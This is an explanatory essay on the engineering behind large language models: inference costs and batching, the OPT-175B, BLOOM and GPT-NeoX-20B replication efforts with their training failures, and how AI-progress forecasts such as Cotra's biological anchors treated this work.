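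The main objection was that few people would need to use the largest model directly. In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small one is much cheaper to run. One reply described how API customers already worked out a prompt on the largest GPT-3 and then moved it to the smallest version that could do the job. Ada, the smallest version, had under a billion parameters by outside estimates. On this view, a large model is worth the cost of training because it is the most reliable way to get a model that is cheap to run.

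The post's author doubted that distillation saved enough. In one Google experiment, a model distilled to a fifth of the size lost most of what the larger one had gained. Those who disagreed cited the same experiment, in which a model with 99% of the parameters removed still kept about a third of the gain. The author also noted that, as of May 2021, OpenAI sold no cheaper model nearly as good as the largest GPT-3.

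A second objection was that the API price was far above the cost of the hardware. A server with eight A100s rented for $11.57 an hour on a three-year contract. One commenter calculated that, counting only the arithmetic operations, generating text with GPT-3 should cost about 1/250 of what OpenAI charged. The post's author accepted that the lower estimate was probably more realistic.

That calculation assumes that the GPUs run at peak speed, but they rarely come close when generating text. If they reached the 8% of peak shown in the batching table, the gap would shrink from 250-fold to about 20-fold. With one request at a time, it would almost disappear. OpenAI probably charged well above its hardware costs, but how far above depended on how many requests it could batch, and it has not published that number.

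OpenAI's traffic in 2021 supports the author's other claim, that using models takes more computing than training them. If the largest GPT-3 wrote all 4.5 billion words a day, it would do as much arithmetic in about five months as its training run did. Inference uses the chips less fully, so it would use as much chip time as training in about 38 days.

### Serving large models since 2022

In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), Google measured the trade-off between speed and cost for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 64 of Google's newer TPU v4 chips. Each request had a 128-token prompt and an 8-token answer.

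| Requests in the batch | Time to read the prompts | Time per token written | Share of peak speed when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 seconds | 32 ms | 1% |
| 64 | 1.1 seconds | 40 ms | 10% |
| 512 | 8.9 seconds | 92 ms | 34% |

The largest batch cut the chip time needed to generate each token by a factor of about 45. However, each user's text was generated almost three times more slowly, and the first word took almost nine seconds to appear. When processing prompts, the chips ran at 39% of peak even with only four requests in the batch.

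The same paper gives times for Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's serving software. A single request took 585 milliseconds on 16 chips that shared every layer, and 866 milliseconds on 24 chips arranged in three pipeline stages of eight. With 256 requests, the 24-chip version took 9.6 seconds and reached 51% of peak speed, the highest in the comparison.

Prices also fell. By January 2023, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the largest basic GPT-3 model at 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, a third of what Mayne had paid, and Ada at a fiftieth of that 2-cent price. In *GPT Tools*, Mayne compares GPT-3's original 6 cents per 1,000 tokens with about 10 cents per million for a later budget model from OpenAI, a 600-fold drop. Because the models are different, that drop reflects both cheaper serving and better small models, as the replies on LessWrong had predicted.

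In autumn 2026, OpenAI added a separately priced "Ultrafast" mode for its GPT-6.1 Sol model. The mode shortens the time between output tokens. Smaller batches and more chips per layer both shorten that time, but they also raise the cost of each token.

Debate about inference cost has shifted from the price of a token to the number of tokens a task needs. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress depends heavily on this extra reasoning, which developers must pay for again at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that serving more users spreads the cost of training but not of inference, but it stresses that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger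 tasks use more compute"* adds that total spending can rise because models now take on larger jobs, and concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending on inference.

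## OPT-175B and other attempts to repeat GPT-3

Meta (formerly Facebook) released OPT-175B in May 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper. It was the first published model whose makers set out to copy GPT-3. Meta also released the team's logbook, so outsiders can follow the training almost day by day. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, two other projects of the time, were similarly open. An international collaboration trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on a French state supercomputer. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also wanted to repeat GPT-3, but its GPT-NeoX-20B had only 20 billion parameters.

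### Five engineers and three months

Susan Zhang, first author of the OPT paper, described the project at a workshop in December 2022. According to the unofficial notes in Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that uninterrupted training would take 33 days, leaving about two months to choose the settings.

OPT-175B had GPT-3's depth, width and number of attention heads. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that they trained it on 992 A100s with 80 GB of memory each. They combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with FSDP, Facebook's version of ZeRO's stage 3. Each batch held 2 million tokens, about one sequence per GPU. In NVIDIA's 2021 tests with so little work per GPU, stage 3 without tensor parallelism reached only 44 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The combination used for OPT-175B reached up to 147, or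 47% of peak.

The OPT-175B team made about ten false starts in the first month. It began with settings from other work at Meta, moved towards those of GPT-3, and often went back to an earlier configuration. One problem was a bug in the tensor-parallel code. Run 11 was the first attempt at the full training, and instabilities continued into run 12.

The reference page *OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, though Zhang gave 56. Meta's final update put the total computation at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The page calculates from these figures that the job was running only 52 to 59% of the time.

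The total is about a third more than the 6-FLOP rule gives for 300 billion tokens, probably because it counts the forward pass that activation checkpointing repeats. Not counting that pass, the GPUs reached at most about 35% of their peak speed, much the same as in NVIDIA's tests on a model of this size.

### Loss divergences

During training, OPT-175B's loss sometimes shot up and did not come back down. Zhang and colleagues trained in fp16 with loss scaling, and their software lowered the scaling factor whenever a number overflowed. They noticed that when the loss diverged, the activations in the last layer also jumped and the scaling factor crashed to zero. Larger activations would explain the crash, because they cause more overflows. Once the factor is close to zero, the gradients vanish and the model can no longer learn.

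To recover, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued training. They looked for a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing. Early in the run they also lowered the limit on the overall size of the gradients from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped with stability.

They tried other repairs on the live model, with mixed results:

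- They replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages. The model soon stopped improving, and they switched back.
- They reset the scaling factor by hand, which rescued the run from some divergences but not from others.
- They moved to a newer version of Megatron-LM, which restrained the activations and also ran faster.

The number format was probably part of the cause. The A100 supports bf16, which rarely overflows. According to Teague, Zhang told the workshop that not using bf16 had been an oversight. She also said that many of the problems were hard to reproduce on smaller models, and that the team had no formal process for systematic experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

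### Broken machines

Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over the two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers, took the faulty ones out of use and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 servers, and from the difference between that number and the number of manual restarts they estimate that the software restarted the job automatically more than 70 times. If each server had eight GPUs, the job ran on 124 servers, almost as many as the team removed.

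The engineers learned to keep some GPUs in reserve to swap in. While trying to refill the reserve, the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster", according to a logbook passage that readers quoted in an online discussion started by nharada. Another reader concluded from the logbook that the team could not fully use its GPUs until more than halfway through the project.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* presents the 114-page logbook as part of a policy of responsible publication. Such records are rare. *ML Engineering* (2024), a guide to training large models, lists only four public logbooks from 2021 and 2022, two of them from the BLOOM project.

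### How good the copy was

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the standard language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did worse on three. With examples in the prompt, it did worse on average. Some of the difference may come from the testing, since Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test even by querying GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. The training text was also different and smaller, at about 180 billion tokens, so a schedule of 300 billion tokens went through much of it twice.

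Meta let anyone download the versions up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers access to the largest on request.

### BLOOM: a failed model first

Hugging Face started the BLOOM project, which hundreds of researchers worked on under the name BigScience. Before BLOOM, the engineers spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, which do not support bf16. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the result a complete failure because the loss kept diverging.

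The team tried other learning rates, gradient clipping limits and Adam settings. After one halving of the learning rate, the loss still spiked and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Adding a layer normalisation just after the embedding layer made training much more stable, and the team kept it for BLOOM, but it did not fix training for the 104-billion-parameter model.

The fix was to switch from fp16 to bf16. In January 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer, wrote a bf16 optimizer that kept an fp32 copy of the weights and added up gradients in fp32. BLOOM was trained with it and had only one loss spike, from which it recovered quickly. This is good evidence that fp16 caused much of the trouble, although BLOOM also differed from OPT in its data and network.

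Training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience (2022), and took about three and a half months. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), lists 384 A100s in 48 servers, with 4 more in reserve, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. GENCI, the French state body that owns the machine, gives the speed as 156 teraFLOP/s per GPU, half of peak.

The engineers called the two months before training began the hardest part. They got the A100s at the last moment and were still debugging the new optimizer. Some faults appeared only when all 48 servers ran together. The program hung until the team divided the optimizer's work into smaller groups and made each GPU finish one operation before starting the next.

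BLOOM covers 46 human languages, so its vocabulary table had about 250,000 entries and took up 7.2 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for an ordinary layer. If the software had ignored the table when dividing the layers into pipeline stages, the first and last stages would have needed much more memory than the rest, so the team made the software count the table as a layer at each end.

During training, one or two GPUs failed each week. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure erased about an hour and a half of work on average. Together, these losses came to a little over 1% of the training time. Full disks and a bug in PyTorch caused stops of 5 to 10 hours.

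BLOOM needed about 87,000 updates, which would take 109 days at its normal pace of 100 every three hours. The project used 1.08 million GPU-hours, equal to 117 days on 384 GPUs. By this estimate, BLOOM was training more than 90% of the time. The comparison with OPT is rough, because OPT's figure of 52 to 59% assumes it always ran at top speed.

A small team ran the model day to day, though Hugging Face had assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and DeepSpeed's developers had spent many weeks on the project's needs. Usually one person watched the training, and colleagues in Europe and western Canada shared the night coverage. The supercomputer's job software let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the engineers built a switch that let anyone in the group stop it.

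The final run also accounted for only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing. Intermediate training runs, tests and other work made up the rest.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's team included Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student in 2019. The team first used free TPUs from Google, which were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. It then got free GPUs from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its machines.

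In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting model, which they believed was the largest dense language model of its kind that anyone could download. They trained it on 96 A100s with 40 GB each, in 12 servers. One copy of the model needed 320 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, which would have filled a server's GPU memory and left no room for activations. ZeRO's stage 1 divided the optimizer state among the 12 copies, reducing the memory each GPU needed for all three from 40 GB to 12.5 GB. Within each server, pairs of GPUs split each layer and the layers formed a four-stage pipeline, so only gradient averaging used the network between servers.

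The network computes its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel and adds the results, so each layer needs one all-reduce in each direction instead of two. This had made training 15% faster in an earlier program. The two blocks should have shared one layer normalisation, but a coding mistake gave each its own. The team noticed when training was too far along to restart. Later tests on small models showed no difference in performance.

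| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion | 20 billion |
| A100 GPUs | 992 | 384 | 96 |
| Best speed per GPU | 147 teraFLOP/s | 156 teraFLOP/s | 117 teraFLOP/s |
| Tokens | about 300 billion | 366 billion | about 470 billion |
| Computation by the 6-FLOP rule | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, thinks EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters for lack of GPUs, since CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Sid Black, the model's main developer, told him there was a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because the team never had to face the problems of a much larger run. He still gave the team more than a 20% chance of succeeding by February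 2022 if it had had enough GPUs from the start.

By one participant's account, though, members chose not to go further. The explanations are compatible. At 117 teraFLOP/s each, the 96 GPUs would have needed almost eleven months for GPT-3's training run, and few groups would choose to spend that long on one model. Black and colleagues also wanted a model that outside researchers could study, including for work on AI safety, and 20 billion parameters was large enough for that.

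### What the shared code saved

All three projects built on code that NVIDIA and Microsoft had released for free, whereas OpenAI had needed to work out for itself how to split GPT-3 across GPUs. OPT used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and initialized its weights using the settings in that codebase, which included a script for training a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI built its program on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and BLOOM used a combination of the two.

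The speeds in the table show how much this helped. EleutherAI had a tenth as many GPUs as Meta, with half the memory on each, but each GPU ran at 80% of the speed of Meta's. Black told Cottier that he had qualms about both libraries but that Megatron-LM was "really fast". The code could not prevent diverging losses, broken servers or faults that appeared only at full size. The BLOOM team also had help from the people who wrote the code.

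In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Cottier estimates that, using their method, a model of 15 billion parameters, smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computation if its developers could collect roughly a trillion tokens of training text.

### Cottier's estimates

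Cottier surveyed the models published up to September 2022 and found 13 that he judged similar to GPT-3. He examined some in detail, interviewed people who had worked on large models, and gave most of his estimates with a 90% confidence interval. Many of the estimates are best guesses, because few developers publish their costs or the size of their teams.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
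|---|---|---|
| Final training run, GPT-3 | $12 million | $5–33 million |
| Final training run, OPT-175B | $1.7 million | $1.5–2.3 million |
| Share of the team working on infrastructure | 40% | 15–60% |
| Computing budget for a leading lab to match GPT-3 by May 2022 | $2 million | $0.5–5 million |
| Computing budget for four people with two years' experience between them | $10 million | $3–30 million |

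He attributes the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run mainly to the A100, which cost about as much to rent as the V100 but had 2.5 times the peak speed and more than twice the memory.

The $1.7 million figure for OPT-175B probably leaves out much of what the project cost. It comes to $2.16 per GPU-hour for 992 GPUs over 33 days. Over the 63 days the run took, it comes to $1.13, less than the $1.45 per GPU-hour that A100s cost on a three-year contract in 2021. At the contract rate, 1,000 GPUs for the team's three months would have cost about $3.2 million, which would mean that the preparation and interruptions cost nearly as much as the final run.

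The last two rows of Cottier's table come from a simple model of how skill replaces money. It assumes that a more skilled team uses its chips more fully, spends less on failed runs and pays less for each operation. Cottier was 70% confident that the results were roughly right. He also warned that his model treats the relation between experience and utilisation as linear, when the real relation did not look linear. EleutherAI's high speed supports that warning.

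Cottier counted about 23 months from GPT-3's publication to the first explicit replication, OPT-175B, but only 7 until DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The 23 months run to OPT's publication, while the 7 run to the end of 2020, by which time DeepMind had trained Gopher, though it published the model a year later. Meta had finished training OPT after about 19 months.

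The 23-month figure also depends on counting OPT-175B as a true replication. Cottier later wrote that he probably would not count it as one if he were starting again.

### Money, skill and the decision to try

Cottier ranks access to computing as the largest obstacle. He estimates that computing made up 87% (interval 64 to 98%) of the combined cost of chips and salaries for such a model. Every model he found came from a well-funded AI company or a collaboration with one. Groups without money could train only what donated chips allowed. GENCI's grant was large enough for BLOOM, and CoreWeave's GPUs were enough for GPT-NeoX-20B.

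Expertise, the second obstacle on Cottier's list, is a bigger barrier than a comparison of bills suggests, because a salary does not show how hard it is to find the person. Researchers told Cottier that universities struggled to hire engineers who could build software for distributed training, and that such work did not fit what a doctoral student needs to produce. Skill also affects the computing bill. One researcher said that a team needs enough chips to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail. BigScience's months on the 104-billion-parameter model and Meta's ten false starts both fit this account.

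Google and DeepMind had both chips and engineers, but Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that scaling up models was worthwhile. He guesses that GPT-3's publication brought forward both companies' work on larger models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

Meta began the run 17 months after the GPT-3 paper and had the model two months later, which suggests that a company of its kind did not need two years to engineer the run itself. During those 17 months, NVIDIA published its combined method, Microsoft released stage 3 of ZeRO, and A100s became available in large numbers. Without them, a team of five could hardly have prepared the run in a month. The delay therefore includes engineering, much of it done by other companies.

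### Failures in later training runs

Machines still fail during training at about the same rate per GPU, but recovery has become much more automatic. The table shows GPU-hours per failure, calculated from several reports. The figures are not strictly comparable because some teams count network and software faults, while others count only broken hardware.

| Model | GPUs | Reported failures | GPU-hours per failure |
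|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2021–2022) | 992 | about 105 restarts in two months | about 14,000 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 384 | 1–2 a week | about 43,000 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | about 51,000 |
| K2 (reported 2025) | 480 | almost every week | about 80,000 |

The Llama 3 figure comes from a talk by sam.onl (2026). *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, gives 466 for the same run, probably because it includes stops for planned maintenance. Per GPU, Meta's newer cluster was about as reliable as BLOOM's, but with 16,384 GPUs it had a failure every three hours, compared with every four or five days for BLOOM.

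BLOOM's routine would not have worked at that rate. Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes time C, that the team saves one every T hours, and that failures come every M hours. The share of time lost is then roughly

C / T + T / 2M

BLOOM's training run saved a checkpoint every 3 hours and had a failure every 112 hours on average, so redoing lost work took 1.3% of the time. If failures had come every 3 hours, the same schedule would have lost about half the time. The best interval between checkpoints is the square root of 2CM, where C is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Larger clusters fail more often, so they must save more often, which is practical only if each save is quick.

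Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that teams can solve this by keeping checkpoints in the GPUs' own memory instead of writing them to disk. Its example failure rate for NVIDIA's H100 is one per 50,000 hours, at which a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. If each save took a minute, training would hardly advance, but if it took a second, saving and redoing lost work would take up about 10% of the time. Finding the broken machine and restarting would add to that.

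About a third of OPT's restarts needed manual intervention. For Llama 3, sam.onl reports that automatic systems handled 99% of recoveries. Smaller teams still use methods similar to BLOOM's. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. After each hardware failure, the engineers swapped in a spare server and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

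Detecting faulty hardware is harder than replacing it, as OpenAI had found with GPUs that malfunctioned without reporting an error. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that most hardware failures on the team's 4,096 A100s came from damaged GPU memory. The cloud provider assigned a new, anonymous set of servers at every restart, so the team could not keep a list of suspect machines. Like OpenAI, the team ran test calculations on the GPUs, using large matrix multiplications at every start-up.

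Predicting failures has proved difficult too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs between August and December 2025. The engineers compared 751 measurements taken around ten GPU failures and found none that gave a consistent warning across the different types of failure. They also ran into a storage bottleneck that appeared only with about 60 servers and not in tests on two to four. Some of BLOOM's faults had likewise appeared only with 48 servers.

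By 2026 this knowledge was being taught. Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), for people who know supercomputers but not language models, covers fault-tolerant training and automatic restarts as well as batch sizes and data preparation.

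## How forecasts of AI progress treated this work

Most forecasts of AI progress in these years treated a large training run as something a company could buy. Forecasters estimated how much computation a future model would need, what it would cost, and when somebody would pay for it. They accounted for the work of getting thousands of chips to train one model with a fixed percentage, or ignored it. Ignoring it made little difference to forecasts decades ahead, but could make a forecast months ahead badly wrong.

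### The overhang forecast of July 2020

Two months after the GPT-3 paper, Andy Jones asked on the forum LessWrong whether AI was in an "overhang", a period in which companies could already build far more powerful systems but had not realised it. He thought GPT-3 would make them realise it, and expected Google, Facebook and others to begin projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

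Jones argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could easily afford a project costing $1 billion or more. He put GPT-3's computing at $5 million and guessed another $10 million for labour, judging by the paper's author list and OpenAI's size. Each of the three companies spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on buildings and equipment. Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars, a technology Jones thought was much further from market.

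He also argued that the price of computing could fall much further. The $5 million estimate assumed V100s that cost $10,000 each, ran at 30 teraFLOP/s and lasted a year. He used a gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti, as a lower bound. The last two rows apply his prices to the 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days that GPT-3 took, which gives a little less than the $5 million he quoted.

| | V100 estimate | Gaming-card lower bound |
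|---|---|---|
| Price of one GPU | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Assumed speed | 30 teraFLOP/s | 125 teraFLOP/s |
| Cost of one petaFLOP/s-day | about $1,000 | about $25 |
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| A model 100 times larger | $364 million | $9 million |

The lower bound is 40 times cheaper, and both parts of that gap depend on engineering. A factor of four comes from speed. Jones assumed that a V100 reaches 30 teraFLOP/s without its specialised matrix units, and expected more once software used them. But Shoeybi and colleagues measured 39 teraFLOP/s with those units in use, on a model small enough for one chip, so most of the speedup Jones expected was the ordinary gap between a chip's peak speed and its speed on a real job.

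The other factor of ten comes from buying gaming cards, which lack the memory and fast links needed for a model split across chips. In 2023, NVIDIA's best gaming card did about as much low-precision arithmetic as an A100 for a tenth of the price, but it exchanged data with other chips at about a tenth of the speed. Jones suspected an obstacle of this kind. He wrote that other bottlenecks must exist, or GPT-3 would have come much sooner, but he still thought $25 was a useful lower bound.

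Jones then listed seven constraints other than money, including networking. "Networking 500 V100 together is one challenge," he wrote, but networking 500,000 was "another entirely". The numbers follow from his estimate that GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years to train. Five hundred V100s could train it in a year, and 500,000 could train a model a thousand times larger. He said he did not know enough about distributed training to tell whether this was "a very sensible constraint or a very dumb one". He guessed that engineers could design algorithms around it, though testing them might take longer than a few months.

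That last remark weakens the case for his own timescale, and so does his point about supply. By his figures, the V100s for GPT-3 came to about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's sales.

### What happened instead

Nine months later nobody had announced a project of that size. Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He took "measured in months" to mean at most 18 months. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within that time, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely.

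He blamed the people with the money, who had proved much harder to persuade than he expected. GPT-3 had changed his own mind so much that he dropped what he was doing to work on AI safety, and he had assumed others would react in roughly the same way. He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects. He did not return to the question about the network.

NVIDIA's 2021 results, published at about the same time, allow a rough check. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues measured for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, a run with ten times GPT-3's computation would take 98 days. A run with 100 times would take 2.7 years, and finishing it in three months would need about 33,000 A100s, eleven times as many as in the largest test. Jones's explanation is therefore reasonable for the tenfold project, since a company that wanted one could have started from published methods.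 But no public work had yet shown efficient training at the scale the hundredfold project needed, so a willing funder would still have had to wait.

Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Outside estimates put its training computation at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 64 times GPT-3's, on about 25,000 A100s. Jones was right that much larger projects would follow, but they took years to arrive.

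People who trained large models seem to have expected this. In the discussion of the post, one reader said the ones they knew were confident of seeing models with 100 trillion parameters before the end of the decade, but not within two years.

### "AI and Compute"

Two years before Jones's post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", had treated engineering as central to the growth in computation used for AI. OpenAI estimated that the computation behind well-known AI results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Better chips explained part of this growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

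OpenAI divided the history into periods according to how many chips could usefully work together:

| Period | Typical large result | What held size back |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Rarely used GPUs | Few researchers trained networks on GPUs |
| 2012–2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | Software for training on many GPUs was uncommon |
| 2014–2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | Diminishing returns from data parallelism |
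| 2016–2017 | Up to hundreds of GPUs, or TPUs | Limits rose through huge batches, automated searches over network designs and faster links |

In its forecast, OpenAI expected cost to limit parallelism eventually and physics to limit the chips. The world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware, so both limits looked distant, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The forecast left out engineering, including how long engineers would need for each further jump in the number of chips.

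The trend did slow. GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, as the independent writer Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). If the largest runs had kept growing tenfold a year, the pace OpenAI had reported, the largest run of May 2020 would have used more than a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3. A later count of models up to mid-2021 put the doubling time since 2012 at 6.2 months.

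OpenAI's treatment of utilisation was careful for its time. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by the training time and assumed that the chips had reached 33% of peak, "based on our own experience". They aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. For several results they did the sum both ways, and dividing one answer by the other gives the utilisation that each job actually reached:

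| Result | GPUs | Operations counted, in petaFLOP/s-days | What the GPUs could have done at peak | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2 | 0.0054 | 0.017 | 31% |
| VGG (images) | 4 | 0.098 | 0.31 | 32% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 8 | 0.085 | 0.28 | 30% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 16 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 22 | 94 | 23% |

The one-third figure was a fair summary of these five jobs, but all of them were easy to split across chips. Four used 16 GPUs or fewer. The fifth used 800 GPUs to train 12,800 separate small networks, so the GPUs needed to exchange little data.

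The same figure proved about right for models the size of GPT-3, which reached 34% of peak in NVIDIA's 2021 tests. That efficiency was due to the engineers rather than the chips. When Microsoft scaled the 2019 version of Megatron-LM to 100 billion parameters, each V100 ran at 2% of its peak.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of the period. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she was trying to predict when someone could afford to train a single model that, if copied and used everywhere, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

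Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimates how much computation such a model would take. Her anchors are quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. For the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, the formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation needed for one second of the model's experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP in her central estimate. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. K × P^α is the number of such stretches the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters, P. Her central estimate for P was about 300 trillion. The median result ranges from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H. The low end is 30 million times the computation used to train GPT-3.

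The other half of the forecast is how much computation people will be able to buy. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts by a writer trained in hardware engineering, breaks this half into three parts that Cotra multiplied together: the price of computing, which she expected to halve every 2.5 years; spending on one run, which she expected to eventually reach as much as 1% of the largest economy's output; and the computation needed, which she expected better algorithms to halve every two to three years. She assumed that the chips reach about a third of their peak speed.

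In this model, a company can train any system in the first year it can afford to. The model sets no limit on how many chips can work on one system and leaves out the months between having the money and having a working run. Utilisation stays at a third regardless of the run's size, and communication between chips affects the forecast only through the price of computing. Cotra thought that computing could become 144 times cheaper in about 20 years, with a factor of six of that coming from chips better suited to deep learning, including faster links.

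She estimated that a whole project, including experiments and salaries, cost 10 to 100 times as much as the final training run, and she expected that ratio to fall. But she forecast spending on the final run alone, so engineering labour does not affect the forecast date.

In a footnote, Cotra expected that for the longest horizons the model would have to make thousands of forward passes per second, because training would otherwise take too long. If the model learns by acting, it must take its steps one after another. A model of 300 trillion parameters occupies 600 TB at 2 bytes each, so each layer would have to be split across about 670,000 V100s just to read all the weights in a thousandth of a second. If the network also had GPT-3's 96 layers and the 20-microsecond delay per all-reduce assumed earlier for serving GPT-3, it could not exceed about 260 passes per second on any number of chips.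 Cotra was writing about machines decades away, which may be much faster, but a budget in FLOP would not reveal this kind of limit.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Ajeya Cotra's headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Why the engineering is easy to miss

Cotra, Jones and OpenAI's analysts all tried to get the numbers right and were open about their doubts. Several features of the work of training and running large models across many machines make it hard for outsiders to see.

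Research papers give this work little space. The GPT-3 paper covers it in a few sentences, so Jones had to guess the labour cost from the length of the author list. OpenAI's analysts had a similar problem in 2018, because some papers left out details of the computation that their authors could not make public.

FLOP totals also leave out this work, because they count only the arithmetic that went into the model. In NVIDIA's tests, one way of splitting a GPT-3-sized run would take about three times as long as another on the same GPUs, though both have the same total. The totals also exclude idle time and false starts. The arithmetic in OPT-175B's final run was about 13% of what Meta's 1,000 GPUs could have done in the three months set aside for the project. An estimate that assumed the usual one-third utilization over those three months would have been more than twice the actual figure.

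Once engineers have solved a problem, the solution often becomes free software, and the next team has to repeat little of the work. The five engineers behind OPT-175B, for example, started from code that others had written. The original difficulty then affects later projects only because teams prefer whatever already works. According to Gwern, OpenAI kept an early-2018 design for GPT-3 mainly because engineers had already debugged the infrastructure for it. He thought that recurrent networks, an older type, would probably have worked as well but were much harder to train across many machines.

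Low prestige may also be a factor. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that researchers first scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste and later called its results obvious and "just 'engineering'".

Forecasters also seldom do this work themselves, as Jones said. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* (2023) tested a forecasting model in which researchers decide when to start a run by weighing today's chips against cheaper future ones. The data did not support the model. Teams often used outdated hardware, and people associated with EleutherAI reported giving little thought to waiting for better chips.

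This last explanation has limits, though. OpenAI's analysts worked among people who trained large models, and they named parallelism as the main historical constraint. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project. She could have asked about distributed training, so leaving it out was probably a judgment about what mattered over decades.

### The case for leaving it out

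Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the main attraction of Cotra's method is that it treats computation as the key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about AI progress with a concrete, measurable quantity. No comparable record of engineering effort exists, so a forecaster who added a term for it would have had to make up the number.

Engineers had to solve the problems of their day to train the models on OpenAI's chart, so the trend line already reflects that work. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that engineers will keep solving such problems at the same rate. The history of utilisation supports this assumption, because engineers kept utilisation at about a third between AlexNet in 2012 and NVIDIA's tests in 2021, even though models grew enormously.

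Mistakes about engineering also have little effect on a long-range forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calculates that Cotra expected effective computation (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a team that reached half the expected utilisation would fall about six and a half months behind. Even a tenfold shortfall would set it back less than two years, while the forecast's 10% and 50% dates are 21 years apart.

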